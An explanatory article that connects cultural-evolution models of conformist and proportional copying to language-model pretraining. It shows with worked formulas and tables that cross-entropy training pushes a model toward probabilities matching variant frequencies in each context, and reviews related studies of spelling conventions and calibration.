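# Does maximum-likelihood pretraining copy variants in proportion to their frequency, or favour the majority?

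## What is the difference between proportional and conformist copying?

Cultural evolution is the study of how words, tools, customs and beliefs spread or die out as people learn them from one another. One of its questions, which also arises for language models, is how the frequency of a practice affects whether a learner adopts it. Theorists call the competing forms of one thing variants, such as two spellings of a word or two ways of cracking a nut. Suppose 70% of a population uses variant A, 30% uses variant B, and a newcomer picks one up by watching. A newcomer who copies proportionally adopts A with probability 0.70. A conformist newcomer adopts A with a higher probability, perhaps 0.75 or 0.85. If the probability is below 0.70, the copying is anti-conformist.

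Proportional copying, which the literature mostly calls unbiased transmission, does not require learners to count how many people use each variant. If 70% of people use variant A, a learner who imitates one person at random has a 70% chance of copying A. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, note that children who copy their parents, or just their mother, also transmit without bias. Barring other forces, a practice followed by 60% of one generation will be followed by 60% of the next, whereas conformist copying might raise that share to 65%. Because this gain repeats in every generation, conformist copying can maintain a tradition.

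### Two formulas

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who put the distinction into mathematical form in the 1980s, imagined a learner who looks at three people chosen at random. Three is the smallest group that can split two to one. If all three use the same variant, the learner adopts it. If they split, a proportional learner would side with the pair two times in three, and Boyd and Richerson add a further D/3 to that probability, where D measures the strength of the conformist tendency and runs from 0 to 1. *Model 5*, a tutorial on simulating cultural change, works through the sum. With A at 70%, a sample of three contains three users of A with probability 0.343, two with probability 0.441 and one with probability 0.189. The chance of adopting A is therefore

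0.343 + 0.441 × (2/3 + D/3) + 0.189 × (1/3 − D/3).

The parts without D add up to exactly 0.70 and the parts with D to 0.084D. Writing p for the frequency of A before learning and p' for the probability of adopting it, the general result is

p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.7 and D = 0.5, this gives 0.742. Even at D = 1, where the learner always copies the majority of the three, p' is only 0.784, because 21.6% of samples contain more users of B than of A.

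The other common formula drops the sample of three and lets the learner survey everybody. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, use it to model how immigrants and their hosts take up each other's customs:

p' = p^f / (p^f + (1 − p)^f).

At f = 1 the formula returns p, which is proportional copying. At f = 2 and p = 0.7 it gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. The formula raises the odds on A to the power f, so f = 2 turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9. Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022) derive the same expression in *Conformity in mate choice* by modelling a learner who looks at a large number of people and picks the most common variant, but with random errors of judgement. Smaller errors give a larger f, and at one particular size of error the learner copies exactly in proportion.

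A plot of p' against p is the learner's transmission curve. For proportional copying it is a straight diagonal line from 0 to 1. For conformist copying it is an S-shaped curve that runs below the diagonal while A is in the minority, crosses it at 0.5 and runs above it once A is in the majority. Both formulas give this shape, but Boyd and Richerson's curve has a slope of 1 + D/2 at the crossing point, so never more than 1.5, and it never raises a variant's frequency by more than about ten percentage points. The exponent curve has a slope of f there, with no upper limit. Nöbel and colleagues prefer the exponent form partly because great tits and fruit flies in experiments have responded so sharply to small majorities that their curves look more like a step than a gentle S.

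Under both formulas, a learner never adopts a variant that nobody uses, but real learners occasionally do. Nöbel and colleagues therefore add an error rate, the probability that the learner picks at random. With f = 2 and an error rate of 10%, a learner adopts a variant at 70% frequency with probability 0.81, but one at 95% with probability 0.948, slightly below its frequency. The same learner is thus conformist towards a moderate majority and slightly anti-conformist towards a near-unanimous one, so a measurement at a single frequency could suggest either.

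### Why following the majority is not enough

In ordinary speech, a conformist is anyone who usually goes along with the majority. That includes the proportional learner, who picks the 70% variant more than twice as often as its rival. For this reason, the textbook chapter *Biased transmission* rejects "copying the majority" as a description of conformity. Kunst and Mesoudi give the example of a newcomer to a society where 60% of people eat with chopsticks. A 60% chance of the newcomer taking up chopsticks would probably count as conformity under traditional definitions in social psychology, but in the study of cultural evolution the chance has to exceed 60%.

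*Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) describes the requirement as an "exaggerated tendency to follow the majority" and shows that much of the evidence for conformity does not meet it. Its main example is Solomon Asch's work of the 1950s, in which subjects chose which of several lines matched a reference line after a group of Asch's confederates had unanimously named a wrong one. In one of these experiments, the number of confederates ranged from one to fifteen. The paper uses that experiment's results to plot the share of subjects who repeated the wrong answer against the confederates' share of the whole group. Every point falls outside the region that conformist copying would occupy.

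Asch compared his subjects with people who judged the lines alone and made almost no errors, so the social influence was clear. But to learn whether a majority will grow, one has to compare the probability of adopting its choice with the majority's present size. Efferson and colleagues are right not to conclude that Asch's subjects were anti-conformist, since the subjects could see the correct answer for themselves, and this worked against the group's influence.

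Their own experiment removed that conflict. Seventy students in Zürich chose repeatedly between two technologies with random payoffs, and some of them saw only how the others' choices were distributed. Part of this group behaved as the conformist model predicts, and the rest did not respond to frequencies at all. People can evidently copy in the strict conformist way, but a group average may describe few of the group's members.

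Papers use these terms differently. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, use "conformity" for any positive relation between a variant's frequency and its adoption. They call the strict kind "hyper-conformity" and proportional copying "linear conformity". Their "weak conformity" means that the learner adopts the majority variant more often than not, but with a probability lower than its frequency. Efferson and colleagues call the same behaviour weak non-conformity. It is a form of anti-conformist copying because it shrinks majorities. The table sorts the terms by what happens to a variant that 70% of people use.

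| Rule | Probability of adopting the 70% variant | Exponent f | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | above 0.70 | above 1 | hyper-conformity (Claidière and colleagues) |
| Proportional | 0.70 | 1 | unbiased transmission; linear conformity (Claidière and colleagues); linear transmission (Efferson and colleagues) |
| Anti-conformist, majority still preferred | between 0.50 and 0.70 | between 0 and 1 | weak conformity (Nöbel and colleagues); weak non-conformity (Efferson and colleagues) |
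| Anti-conformist, minority preferred | below 0.50 | below 0 | anti-conformity (Nöbel and colleagues); strong non-conformity (Efferson and colleagues) |

### Content bias

All of these rules treat the variants as interchangeable, so swapping the labels A and B would change nothing. Often, though, one variant is more attractive, easier or better. A preference for a variant because of what it is, whatever its frequency, is a content bias. Efferson and colleagues give the extreme case of a group whose members all choose one option with a constant probability of 0.8. The group's transmission curve is flat because frequency doesn't affect the choice.

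Claidière, Bowler and colleagues (2014) report a milder case in *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context*. They invited visitors to Edinburgh Zoo to answer questions on cards, either in writing or with a drawing. A board above the desk showed sixteen earlier answers, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% were written, depending on the condition. The 1,344 usable cards, pooled by condition, had the following shares of written answers.

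| Written answers on the board | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers from visitors | 36% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 81% |

Visitors clearly responded to the board, but they also preferred writing to drawing. If the researchers had tested only the 75% condition, they would have seen a 75% majority of writing produce 81% writing and might have reported conformist copying. The 25% condition rules out that interpretation, because drawings were then the 75% majority and visitors drew only half the time. Conformist copying raises the share of whichever variant is in the majority, while a content bias raises the share of the same variant whether it is in the majority or the minority. Claidière and colleagues concluded that the response to frequency was largely linear, with an added preference for writing.

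Researchers have disputed whether an S-shaped curve is good evidence of conformist copying. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) recount the exchange in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*. Alberto Acerbi and colleagues argued that such a curve could also arise from content bias, or from copying only a particular subset of people. Paul Smaldino and colleagues reran the simulations with different and possibly more realistic assumptions. The S-shape disappeared under content bias and appeared only weakly, in some conditions, when learners copied a subset. The S-curve is therefore decent evidence of conformist copying, and it is better evidence when an experimenter has set the frequencies, as at the zoo, than when an observer has only a population's history.

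### More than two variants

Baby names, fashions and answers to an open question have more than two variants, and often none has a majority. In that case, a learner is conformist if it adopts the most common variant, the plurality, with a probability higher than that variant's frequency. With the exponent formula, the probability of adopting a variant is its frequency raised to the power f, divided by the sum of all the variants' frequencies, each raised to the power f.

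If three variants have frequencies of 40%, 35% and 25% and f = 2, the squared frequencies are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.345. Dividing each square by that sum gives about 46%, 36% and 18%. The most common variant gains six points and the least common loses seven. The second most common also gains, by half a point, because at f = 2 a variant gains whenever its frequency exceeds the sum of the squared frequencies, here 34.5%.

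Denton and colleagues extended Boyd and Richerson's three-person model to any number of variants. They found the same threshold above which a variant gains, but smaller changes in frequency. At D = 0.5, the three frequencies become about 41.1%, 35.1% and 23.8%. Other rules have different thresholds. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, a variant gains if its frequency exceeds 1/k, where k is the number of variants. For frequencies of 50%, 35% and 15%, the 1/k rule raises the second most common variant, while the exponent formula at f = 2 lowers it to 31%. Whether a middling variant gains or loses therefore depends on the formula, and the definition of conformist copying specifies only what happens to the most common variant.

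The outcome of conformist copying also depends on how one groups the variants. If one lumps the variants at 35% and 25% together as "not A", variant A, at 40%, becomes the minority of two. The two-variant formula at f = 2 then cuts A to 31%, whereas the three-variant calculation raised it to 46%. Denton and colleagues warn against this kind of lumping, which some models of the spread of innovations adopt for convenience. Under proportional copying, a variant at 40% stays at 40% however one groups the other variants.

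### Where a language model comes in

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developers gather a corpus of text from web pages, books and other sources, which may run to trillions of words, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the capital of France is", for instance, a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a program goes through the corpus and adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and it usually involves a temperature setting, which acts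 on the model's probabilities as the exponent f acts on frequencies.

Comparing a model with a human learner is useful, but the two differ in one respect. The newcomer in the opening example ends up using A or B, so proportions appear only across many newcomers, while a single model assigns a probability to each variant. If 70% of the relevant passages in a corpus spell a word "adviser" and 30% "advisor", a model that copies proportionally gives the two spellings probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 where either could come next, and a thousand samples will contain roughly 700 of one and 300 of the other. A conformist model would give "adviser" a probability above 0.70, such as 0.75 or 0.85, and would do the same for "advisor" if the proportions were reversed.

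We can draw the same transmission curve for a language model by plotting the probability it assigns to a variant against the variant's frequency in the corpus. Just after pretraining, the curve could follow the diagonal (proportional copying), form an S across it (conformist copying), be flatter than the diagonal (anti-conformist copying), or be shifted to one side by something like a content bias.

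## What does cross-entropy training push a model toward?

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's transmission curve is the straight diagonal of proportional copying. Each token in the corpus contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it as the next token. A token given a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.105, and one given 0.1 contributes 2.303. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all tokens, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

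Minimising this average is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The probability of a corpus under a model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities, so the parameters that maximise the corpus's probability also minimise the average. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

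### One context and two variants

Take a single kind of context, such as the passages in which either "adviser" or "advisor" could come next, and treat each spelling as one token. Let p be the share of these passages that contain "adviser" (variant A) and q the probability that the model gives to A. The model then gives B a probability of 1 − q. Each A passage adds −ln q to the loss and each B passage adds −ln(1 − q), so the average is

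L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits this into a part that depends on the model and a part that does not:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and

D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

H(p), the entropy of the data, measures how unpredictable the spelling is for someone who knows the frequencies exactly, and no model can reduce it. D(p‖q), the forward KL divergence, measures the gap between data and model. It is called forward because it weights each variant by its frequency in the data, whereas the reverse divergence weights it by the model's probability. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that both directions have the same optimum, so the choice between them matters only when the model cannot fit the data or is still far from doing so.

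It remains to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Applying this to each logarithm in −D gives

−D = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0.

The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only if q = p. The argument holds for every value of p, so the transmission curve is a diagonal. In the exponent formula of the previous section, f is 1.

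The same argument holds for any number of variants, so frequencies of 40%, 35% and 25% give probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state more generally, in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, that the true distribution of the next word is the unique minimiser of the loss in every context that occurs in the corpus. Contexts that never occur add nothing to the loss, so the loss does not determine the model's probabilities there.

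The following table gives the loss for data that are 70% A and 30% B, with the contributions of the two groups of passages.

| Model's probability for A | From the A passages | From the B passages | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.485 | 0.208 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.156 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.074 | 0.691 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 1.382 | 1.389 |
| 1.00 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

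Raising the model's probability of A from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the loss by 0.176 nats on the A passages but raises it by 0.330 on the B passages, although there are fewer than half as many of them. Exaggerating the majority by twenty points increases the total loss nearly twice as much as understating it by twenty. Cotterell and colleagues note that the loss is infinite whenever a model gives zero probability to anything in its corpus, as this one would to B if it gave A a probability of 1.00. In practice the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so the loss grows without limit as the probability of A approaches 1 but never becomes infinite.

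The same numbers can be read as likelihoods. For ten passages, seven with A and three with B in some fixed order, a model that gives A a probability of 0.70 assigns a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or 0.0022. A model that gives A a probability of 0.90 assigns them 0.0005, which is 4.6 times lower. With a thousand passages in the same proportions, the ratio exceeds 10⁶⁶.

Close to the minimum, however, the loss is quite flat. A model that gave A a probability of 0.75 would already be conformist in the strict sense, but its loss would be only 0.006 nats, or about 1%, above the minimum. At 0.85 the excess is 0.072 nats. Training on this loss therefore penalises gross exaggeration much more strongly than mild exaggeration, and a low loss is weak evidence that a model copies exactly in proportion.

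### The same result from the gradient

Training starts from arbitrary parameters and adjusts them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the reverse of the gradient. These steps lead to the same proportions as solving for the minimum directly, and working through them also shows why a majority does not keep reinforcing itself.

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, its gradient with respect to a token's score is the predicted probability minus the observed one, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other. Saunshi and colleagues derive this difference for language models. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*,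 obtain the same difference for recommender systems that predict which item a user will choose next.

Each A passage therefore pushes A's score up by 1 − q, multiplied by a step size that is the same for all passages and can be left out here. Each B passage pushes B's score up by one minus B's probability, which is q, and pushes A's score down by the same amount. For seven A passages and three B passages, the net push on A's score is

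7(1 − q) − 3q = 7 − 10q.

If the model starts with A's probability at 0.50, the upward pushes from the A passages total 3.5 and the downward pushes from the B passages total 1.5, so the probability rises. At 0.90 the totals are 0.7 up and 2.7 down, so it falls. At 0.70 both totals are 2.1, so the pushes cancel.

The majority variant has more examples, but each one has less effect the better the model already predicts it, while each minority example has more effect the less probability the model gives it. If every passage instead raised its own variant's score by a fixed amount, the seven majority passages would outweigh the three minority ones in every round, the gap between the scores would keep growing, and A's probability would approach 1. This doesn't happen because the logarithm in the loss, together with softmax, makes each example's effect shrink as the model predicts it better.

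### Three losses as three copying rules

Proportional copying is a consequence of this particular loss, and other losses have other optima. Suppose that a training program scored a model by sampling an answer and counting one error whenever the answer differed from the passage. With the same 70/30 data, the expected error rate would be

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

The error rate falls in a straight line as q rises to 1, where the model always answers A and is wrong in 30% of cases. The proportional copier at q = 0.70 guesses worse than this. It is wrong in 42% of cases, because it sometimes says B when the passage has A and sometimes the reverse. The right-or-wrong loss therefore produces the most extreme conformist copying possible. Its transmission curve is a step from 0 to 1 at a frequency of one half, which the exponent formula approaches as f grows without limit.

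Cross-entropy training avoids this because it scores the probability itself and never samples an answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. Under such a score, a weather forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects a worse score from announcing 90%. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and maximum-likelihood estimation is the special case of estimation by proper scores that uses it.

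*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes scoring a forecast only by whether it falls on the right side of 50% as proper but not strictly proper, because it gives all forecasts on the same side the same score. With 70/30 data, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 for the majority variant both have an expected error rate of 30%. A developer who trained or judged a model only by whether its top choice was correct would therefore have no control over the proportions the model produces.

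When the learner must give a single value for a continuous trait, such as the length of a handle, squared error leads to a third rule, which is to give the mean, because expected squared error is lowest there. If 70% of the examples are at 1 and 30% are at 0, the best answer is 0.7, which matches none of the examples. The table compares the three losses on these data. Log loss treats the learner's output as the probability that the value is 1, and the other two treat it as the answer itself.

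| Learner's output | Log loss | Right-or-wrong loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, explains why the average can be a bad answer. One of his test problems is to find the joint angles that bring a robot's hand to a given point. An arm with two joints can usually reach the point with its elbow bent either way, so there are two correct sets of angles. Their average is a straight arm, which overshoots. The error that remains after training on squared error measures how widely the examples scatter on average, but not whether they form separate clusters. Two clusters at 0 and 1 can have the same mean and scatter as a single broad hump around 0.7.

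Squared error can also lead to proportional copying instead of blending. If one codes A as 1 and B as 0 and asks the learner for a probability, the average of the codes is 0.7, which is the frequency of A. Squared error used this way is called the Brier score and, like the logarithmic score, is strictly proper. Bishop shows that squared error and cross-entropy both train a network to output an average of its targets. That average is a list of frequencies when the targets are codes for separate variants, but a compromise between the targets when they are positions on a scale. Text consists of separate tokens, so the first case applies to language models.

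The logarithmic and Brier scores lead to the same proportions, but developers prefer the logarithm partly because it uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. The Brier score for several variants also uses how the model spread the rest of its probability. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) proves that the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper loss that depends on just that one probability.

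The right-or-wrong loss makes sense only for separate variants, such as different spellings of a word. Two measurements on a continuous scale, such as the length of a handle, almost never agree exactly, so nearly every answer would count as wrong. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, prove the stronger result that for continuous quantities no loss function has the most common value as its optimum in general, even among smooth distributions with a single peak.

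### What happens to variety

Sampling from a perfectly fitted model has the same effect as picking a random passage in the corpus that matches the context and copying what came next. The model therefore behaves like the learner in the previous section who imitates one randomly chosen person.

The same holds for longer stretches of text. Suppose that 60% of the matching passages continue with "New York", 10% with "New Jersey" and 30% with "Boston", and that each word is one token. The fitted model gives "New" a probability of 0.7, since 70% of the passages have it next. After "New", it gives "York" a probability of 6/7, since "York" comes next in six of every seven passages that continue with "New". The product is 0.6, the frequency of "New York". Multiplying the probabilities of every token on a page in this way would give the frequency of the whole page.

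Entropy measures how much variety survives. Both the 70/30 data and a model at 0.70 have an entropy of 0.611 nats. A model at 0.90 has an entropy of only 0.325, so its samples contain little more than half as much variety as its sources. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compares the entropy of a model's generated text with its cross-entropy loss on real text, which should be close if the model is accurate. Both figures are 0.611 for the model at 0.70, but they are 0.325 and 0.765 for the model at 0.90.

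A fitted model preserves the difference between variants as well as their frequencies, because each sample contains "adviser" or "advisor" and never an intermediate form. Training on squared error would erase both in a single round, because all learners given the same examples would settle on the same average.

The fitted model also reproduces errors at the rate they occur in the training data. If 30% of the passages that answer a certain question repeat a popular mistake, 30% of the model's sampled answers will repeat it too. A person who had read all the passages might take the agreement of the other 70% as evidence and always give their answer. A learner trained on the right-or-wrong loss would also always give the majority answer, so it would avoid the mistake here but make it every time if most passages contained it. Cross-entropy training also preserves the total rate of errors that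 are individually rare. If 5% of passages misspell a word, in fifty different ways at 0.1% each, then 5% of the samples will misspell it.

Text sampled from a perfectly fitted model should contain each variant as often as the matching training passages did. The loss has no term for truth or quality, so this applies to a minority view whether it is correct or wrong.

### The premises of the derivation

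The result depends on four conditions, which real language models meet only in part.

1. The model has enough capacity to set its probabilities in each kind of context without disturbing the others. The loss for a whole corpus is an average over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs, and only a model with this freedom can minimise every part of the average at once. Han and colleagues make the assumption explicit by giving each context its own set of scores, as if the model were a large table. They add that a real network is not such a table and that the assumption describes the best case. Saunshi and colleagues show one way in which it can fail. Models compute their scores from a list of numbers for each word, and if these lists are shorter than the vocabulary, the loss guarantees a match with the data only for certain weighted sums of the probabilities.

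2. Training continues until it reaches the optimum. The pushes of seven A passages and three B passages cancel only at 0.70, and a program that stops before that point leaves the probability wherever the pushes have taken it.

3. The corpus contains enough examples of each kind of context. The loss draws the model towards the frequencies in its own corpus, which may differ from those among writers in general. If 70% of writers prefer A, a random sample of ten passages contains exactly seven A's only 27% of the time. With 10,000 passages the sample frequency is typically within half a percentage point of 70%. In a context that occurs only once, the frequency of whatever came next is 100%, and a model that minimised the loss completely would predict it with certainty. Cotterell and colleagues state the corresponding theorem. As the corpus grows, the fitted model converges on the distribution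 that produced the text, provided that the texts are independent of one another, that the model is able to represent that distribution and that some further mathematical conditions hold, which they call "quite strong".

4. The program that generates text samples at temperature 1, which means that it uses the model's probabilities as they are. At any other temperature the proportions in the output differ from those that the model has learned, unless the variants happen to be equally common.

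## Which frequencies does the model copy?

Even a perfectly proportional model seldom gives a variant a probability equal to its share of the whole corpus. Cross-entropy training matches probabilities to frequencies in each context, and the text before a word often indicates what kind of writer produced it. A corpus is a mixture distribution, combining sources with different habits, such as British newspapers, American forums and physics papers. A variant's overall frequency is the average of its frequencies in these sources, weighted by each source's share of the corpus.

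Context changes the weights. After "colour", a British newspaper is a likelier source than it was before. If c is the text so far, the best possible prediction for a variant v is

P(v | c) = Σ P(s | c) × P(v | s, c),

where the sum runs over all sources s, and P(s | c) is the share of source s among the passages that contain c. Bayes' rule gives this share: multiply the source's share of the corpus by the frequency with which it produces c, then divide by the total for all sources. A model does not need an internal list of sources to get this right. The loss depends only on the final probability, so any calculation that arrives at it will do.

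### Where a minority variant survives

Suppose that 70% of documents use "-ize" and 30% use "-ise", and that each contains one word that can take either ending. "Colour" appears before that word in 5% of the "-ize" documents, some of them perhaps Canadian, and in 90% of the "-ise" documents. A thousand documents then divide as follows.

| | After "colour" | No "colour" | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
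| "-ize" | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| "-ise" | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Share of "-ise" | 88.5% | 4.3% | 30% |

A perfect model gives "-ise" a probability of 0.885 after "colour". Without context, the odds on "-ise" are 3 to 7. "Colour" is 18 times as common in "-ise" documents as in the others, so seeing it raises the odds to 54 to 7. Over all contexts, "-ise" still gets 30%, or 300 of every 1,000 cases, but 270 of those 300 follow "colour", where it is the more common variant.

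Training strongly favours this use of context. A model that could not tell the two kinds of context apart, and so gave "-ise" a probability of 0.30 everywhere, would have a loss of 0.611 nats on these words, compared with 0.232 for the perfect model.

In this example, a tester could easily misjudge the perfect model. If the tester gave it only passages without "colour", it would continue with "-ize" 95.7% of the time, and a tester who knew only that "-ize" accounts for 70% of uses in the corpus would conclude that the model is conformist. The model's output also depends on the mix of prompts. If 10% of users' prompts contained "colour", it would write "-ise" in about 13% of its answers, less than half the variant's 30% share of the corpus, even though it copies each variant in exact proportion to its frequency in each context.

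Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, studied a real version of this example. They counted how often American and British spellings occur together in C4, a corpus of web pages on which Google trained its T5 model, and in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They then gave the models sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, harbour, and tree" and compared the probabilities of "harbour" and "harbor". The table shows how often the second word follows the same convention as the first.

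| First word | Position of second word | C4 | T5 | OpenWebText | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Adjacent | 91% | 86% | 95% | 87% |
| British | Adjacent | 62% | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| American | Further on | 93% | 83% | 95% | 83% |
| British | Further on | 73% | 52% | 72% | 51% |

When the two words are adjacent, a British spelling shifts both models' probabilities almost exactly as much as their corpora warrant. With ten neutral words in between, the shift is much smaller than in the corpora. About 80% of the words counted in C4 are American, and T5's probabilities are closer to that overall figure than they should be given the context. T5 therefore underestimates the American majority after an American word and, by a larger margin, the British majority after a British one.

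These numbers are only a rough test of proportional copying. The test used an odd kind of sentence, a list of preferred words, and drew its word pairs from a list, whereas the corpus figures count common pairs more often than rare ones. GPT-2's close match also depends on scoring only the second word. When Nielsen and colleagues included the rest of the sentence in the score, the probability of a British spelling straight after a British one fell from 64% to 49%. T5 and GPT-2 are small, early models.

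Instructions are also part of a model's context. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, asked ten models the same encyclopedic questions twice, once requesting an answer in English and once in British English. A program then classified each answer as American or British. Asking for British English reduced the American share of answers from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o, but only from 74% to 70% for StableLM-2-1.6B, a much smaller model. Chat systems such as GPT-4o are also trained to follow instructions after pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate what pretraining contributed.

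The variants may also be answers that were correct at different times. A corpus that spans decades names several people as a country's prime minister, and a date in the context should favour one of them. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, expected such facts to produce several competing answers in a model's output, and the three chat models they tested varied their answers more on changeable facts than on fixed ones. But a passage that supplied a different answer shifted the models less on changeable facts. This is some evidence against the mixture account, under which a passage should shift a divided prediction more than a nearly certain one. However, the models were instruction-trained, and the study used the number of edits on Wikidata, a public database, to estimate how changeable a fact was, because the training corpora were not available to search.

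### Contexts that never repeat

The table of a thousand documents treats 305 of them as one context, but the wording of real documents would differ. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, more than 160 times the number of tokens in a corpus of six trillion. Common phrases recur, but a context of a few dozen tokens matches hardly any other passage in the corpus. A useful proportion therefore has to be calculated over a group of contexts.

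*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that minimising the loss, by default, groups contexts by the model's own predictions. All the contexts in which the model gives "-ise" a probability of 0.885 form one group, and the model is calibrated on that group if "-ise" comes next in 88.5% of them. This requirement is weak, because a model could meet it by giving "-ise" a probability of 0.30 in every context, as "-ise" comes next 30% of the time overall.

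*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for all but a few network sizes, a network with close to the lowest loss possible for its size is calibrated on every large enough group that a smaller network could pick out. For example, a small network might be able to recognise documents that contain "colour", while the model's probabilities for "-ise" are too low in those documents. A slightly larger network could then include the recogniser, correct the error and reduce the loss. Such an improvement is possible at only a few sizes, because the loss cannot keep falling by a noticeable amount as networks grow. The proof covers prediction with two possible outcomes and does not guarantee that training reaches such a low loss.

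In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) bound the gap between a group's predicted and actual frequencies for a network that has not reached the minimum loss. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the bound depends on how far the loss exceeds its minimum. Because the loss is so flat near the minimum, a model could still be off by several percentage points on a group such as Canadian writers, even with a loss close to the minimum.

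A model may recognise narrower groups than a person would choose. Nielsen and colleagues tested T5 with invented words such as "glavour" and "glavor". An English reader would expect the "-our" form after a British spelling, but T5 gave British-looking forms a probability of only 44% in that context, compared with 32% after an American spelling. With real words, the same change of context raised the probability from 14% to 61%. T5 seems to have learned mostly which particular words go together.

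A model that memorised every training document would reproduce the variant used in each one, not a proportion, but proportions can reappear on new text. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained an image classifier to sort photographs into animals and objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The classifier fitted all 50,000 training labels exactly, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

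The classifier gave each photograph a single label, but its labels across all the cats matched the proportions in its training data. If it had followed the majority, it would have labelled every cat an animal. Nakkiran and Bansal prove that a much simpler rule, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training item, also reproduces the training proportions. This may not hold for language models on new text, because they rarely fit their corpora exactly.

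### Shares of text and shares of people

A model that copies variants in proportion to their frequency in the corpus can still misrepresent how common they are among writers. Suppose that 60 people use variant A and write one document each, while 40 people use variant B and write three each. The corpus contains 60 documents with A and 120 with B, so B appears in 67% of the documents but is used by 40% of the people. A model that copies the corpus faithfully will write B two times in three, so the minority's variant makes up most of the output without any conformist or anti-conformist copying.

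Counting occurrences instead of documents gives a different figure. If each B document used its variant ten times and each A document only once, B would have 1,200 of the 1,260 occurrences, or 95%. But 1,080 of those come after an earlier B in the same document, where a model that uses the context would predict B anyway. First occurrences still favour B by 120 to 60, so a perfect model starting a new text would use B 67% of the time and then usually repeat the variant it had used first. It would use B 95% of the time only if its predictions did not depend on what it had already written.

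The distinction also affects published figures for real corpora. Nayeem and Rafiei computed the American share for each word in a list and then combined the results, which gave 75% for spelling in C4. Nielsen and colleagues' data imply about 80%, but they used a different word list and counted pairs of words that occur in the same text. A text with two such words contains one pair and a text with ten contains 45, so long texts weigh far more heavily when pairs are counted. For vocabulary differences, such as "truck" and "lorry", Nayeem and Rafiei found an American share of only 67%.

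Researchers who study children and apes face the same choice of unit. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that "copy the majority" can mean copying what most individuals do or copying the behaviour that occurs most often. In *The development of human social learning across seven societies*, van Leeuwen, Cohen and colleagues (2018) used a task that separates the two. Children watched a video of a box with three coloured pipes. Three children each dropped one ball into the same pipe, and a fourth child dropped three balls into another. Each ball earned a toy. Both pipes were used three times, so a learner who copied a random demonstration would choose the three children's pipe half the time, while one who copied a random child would choose it 75% of the time.

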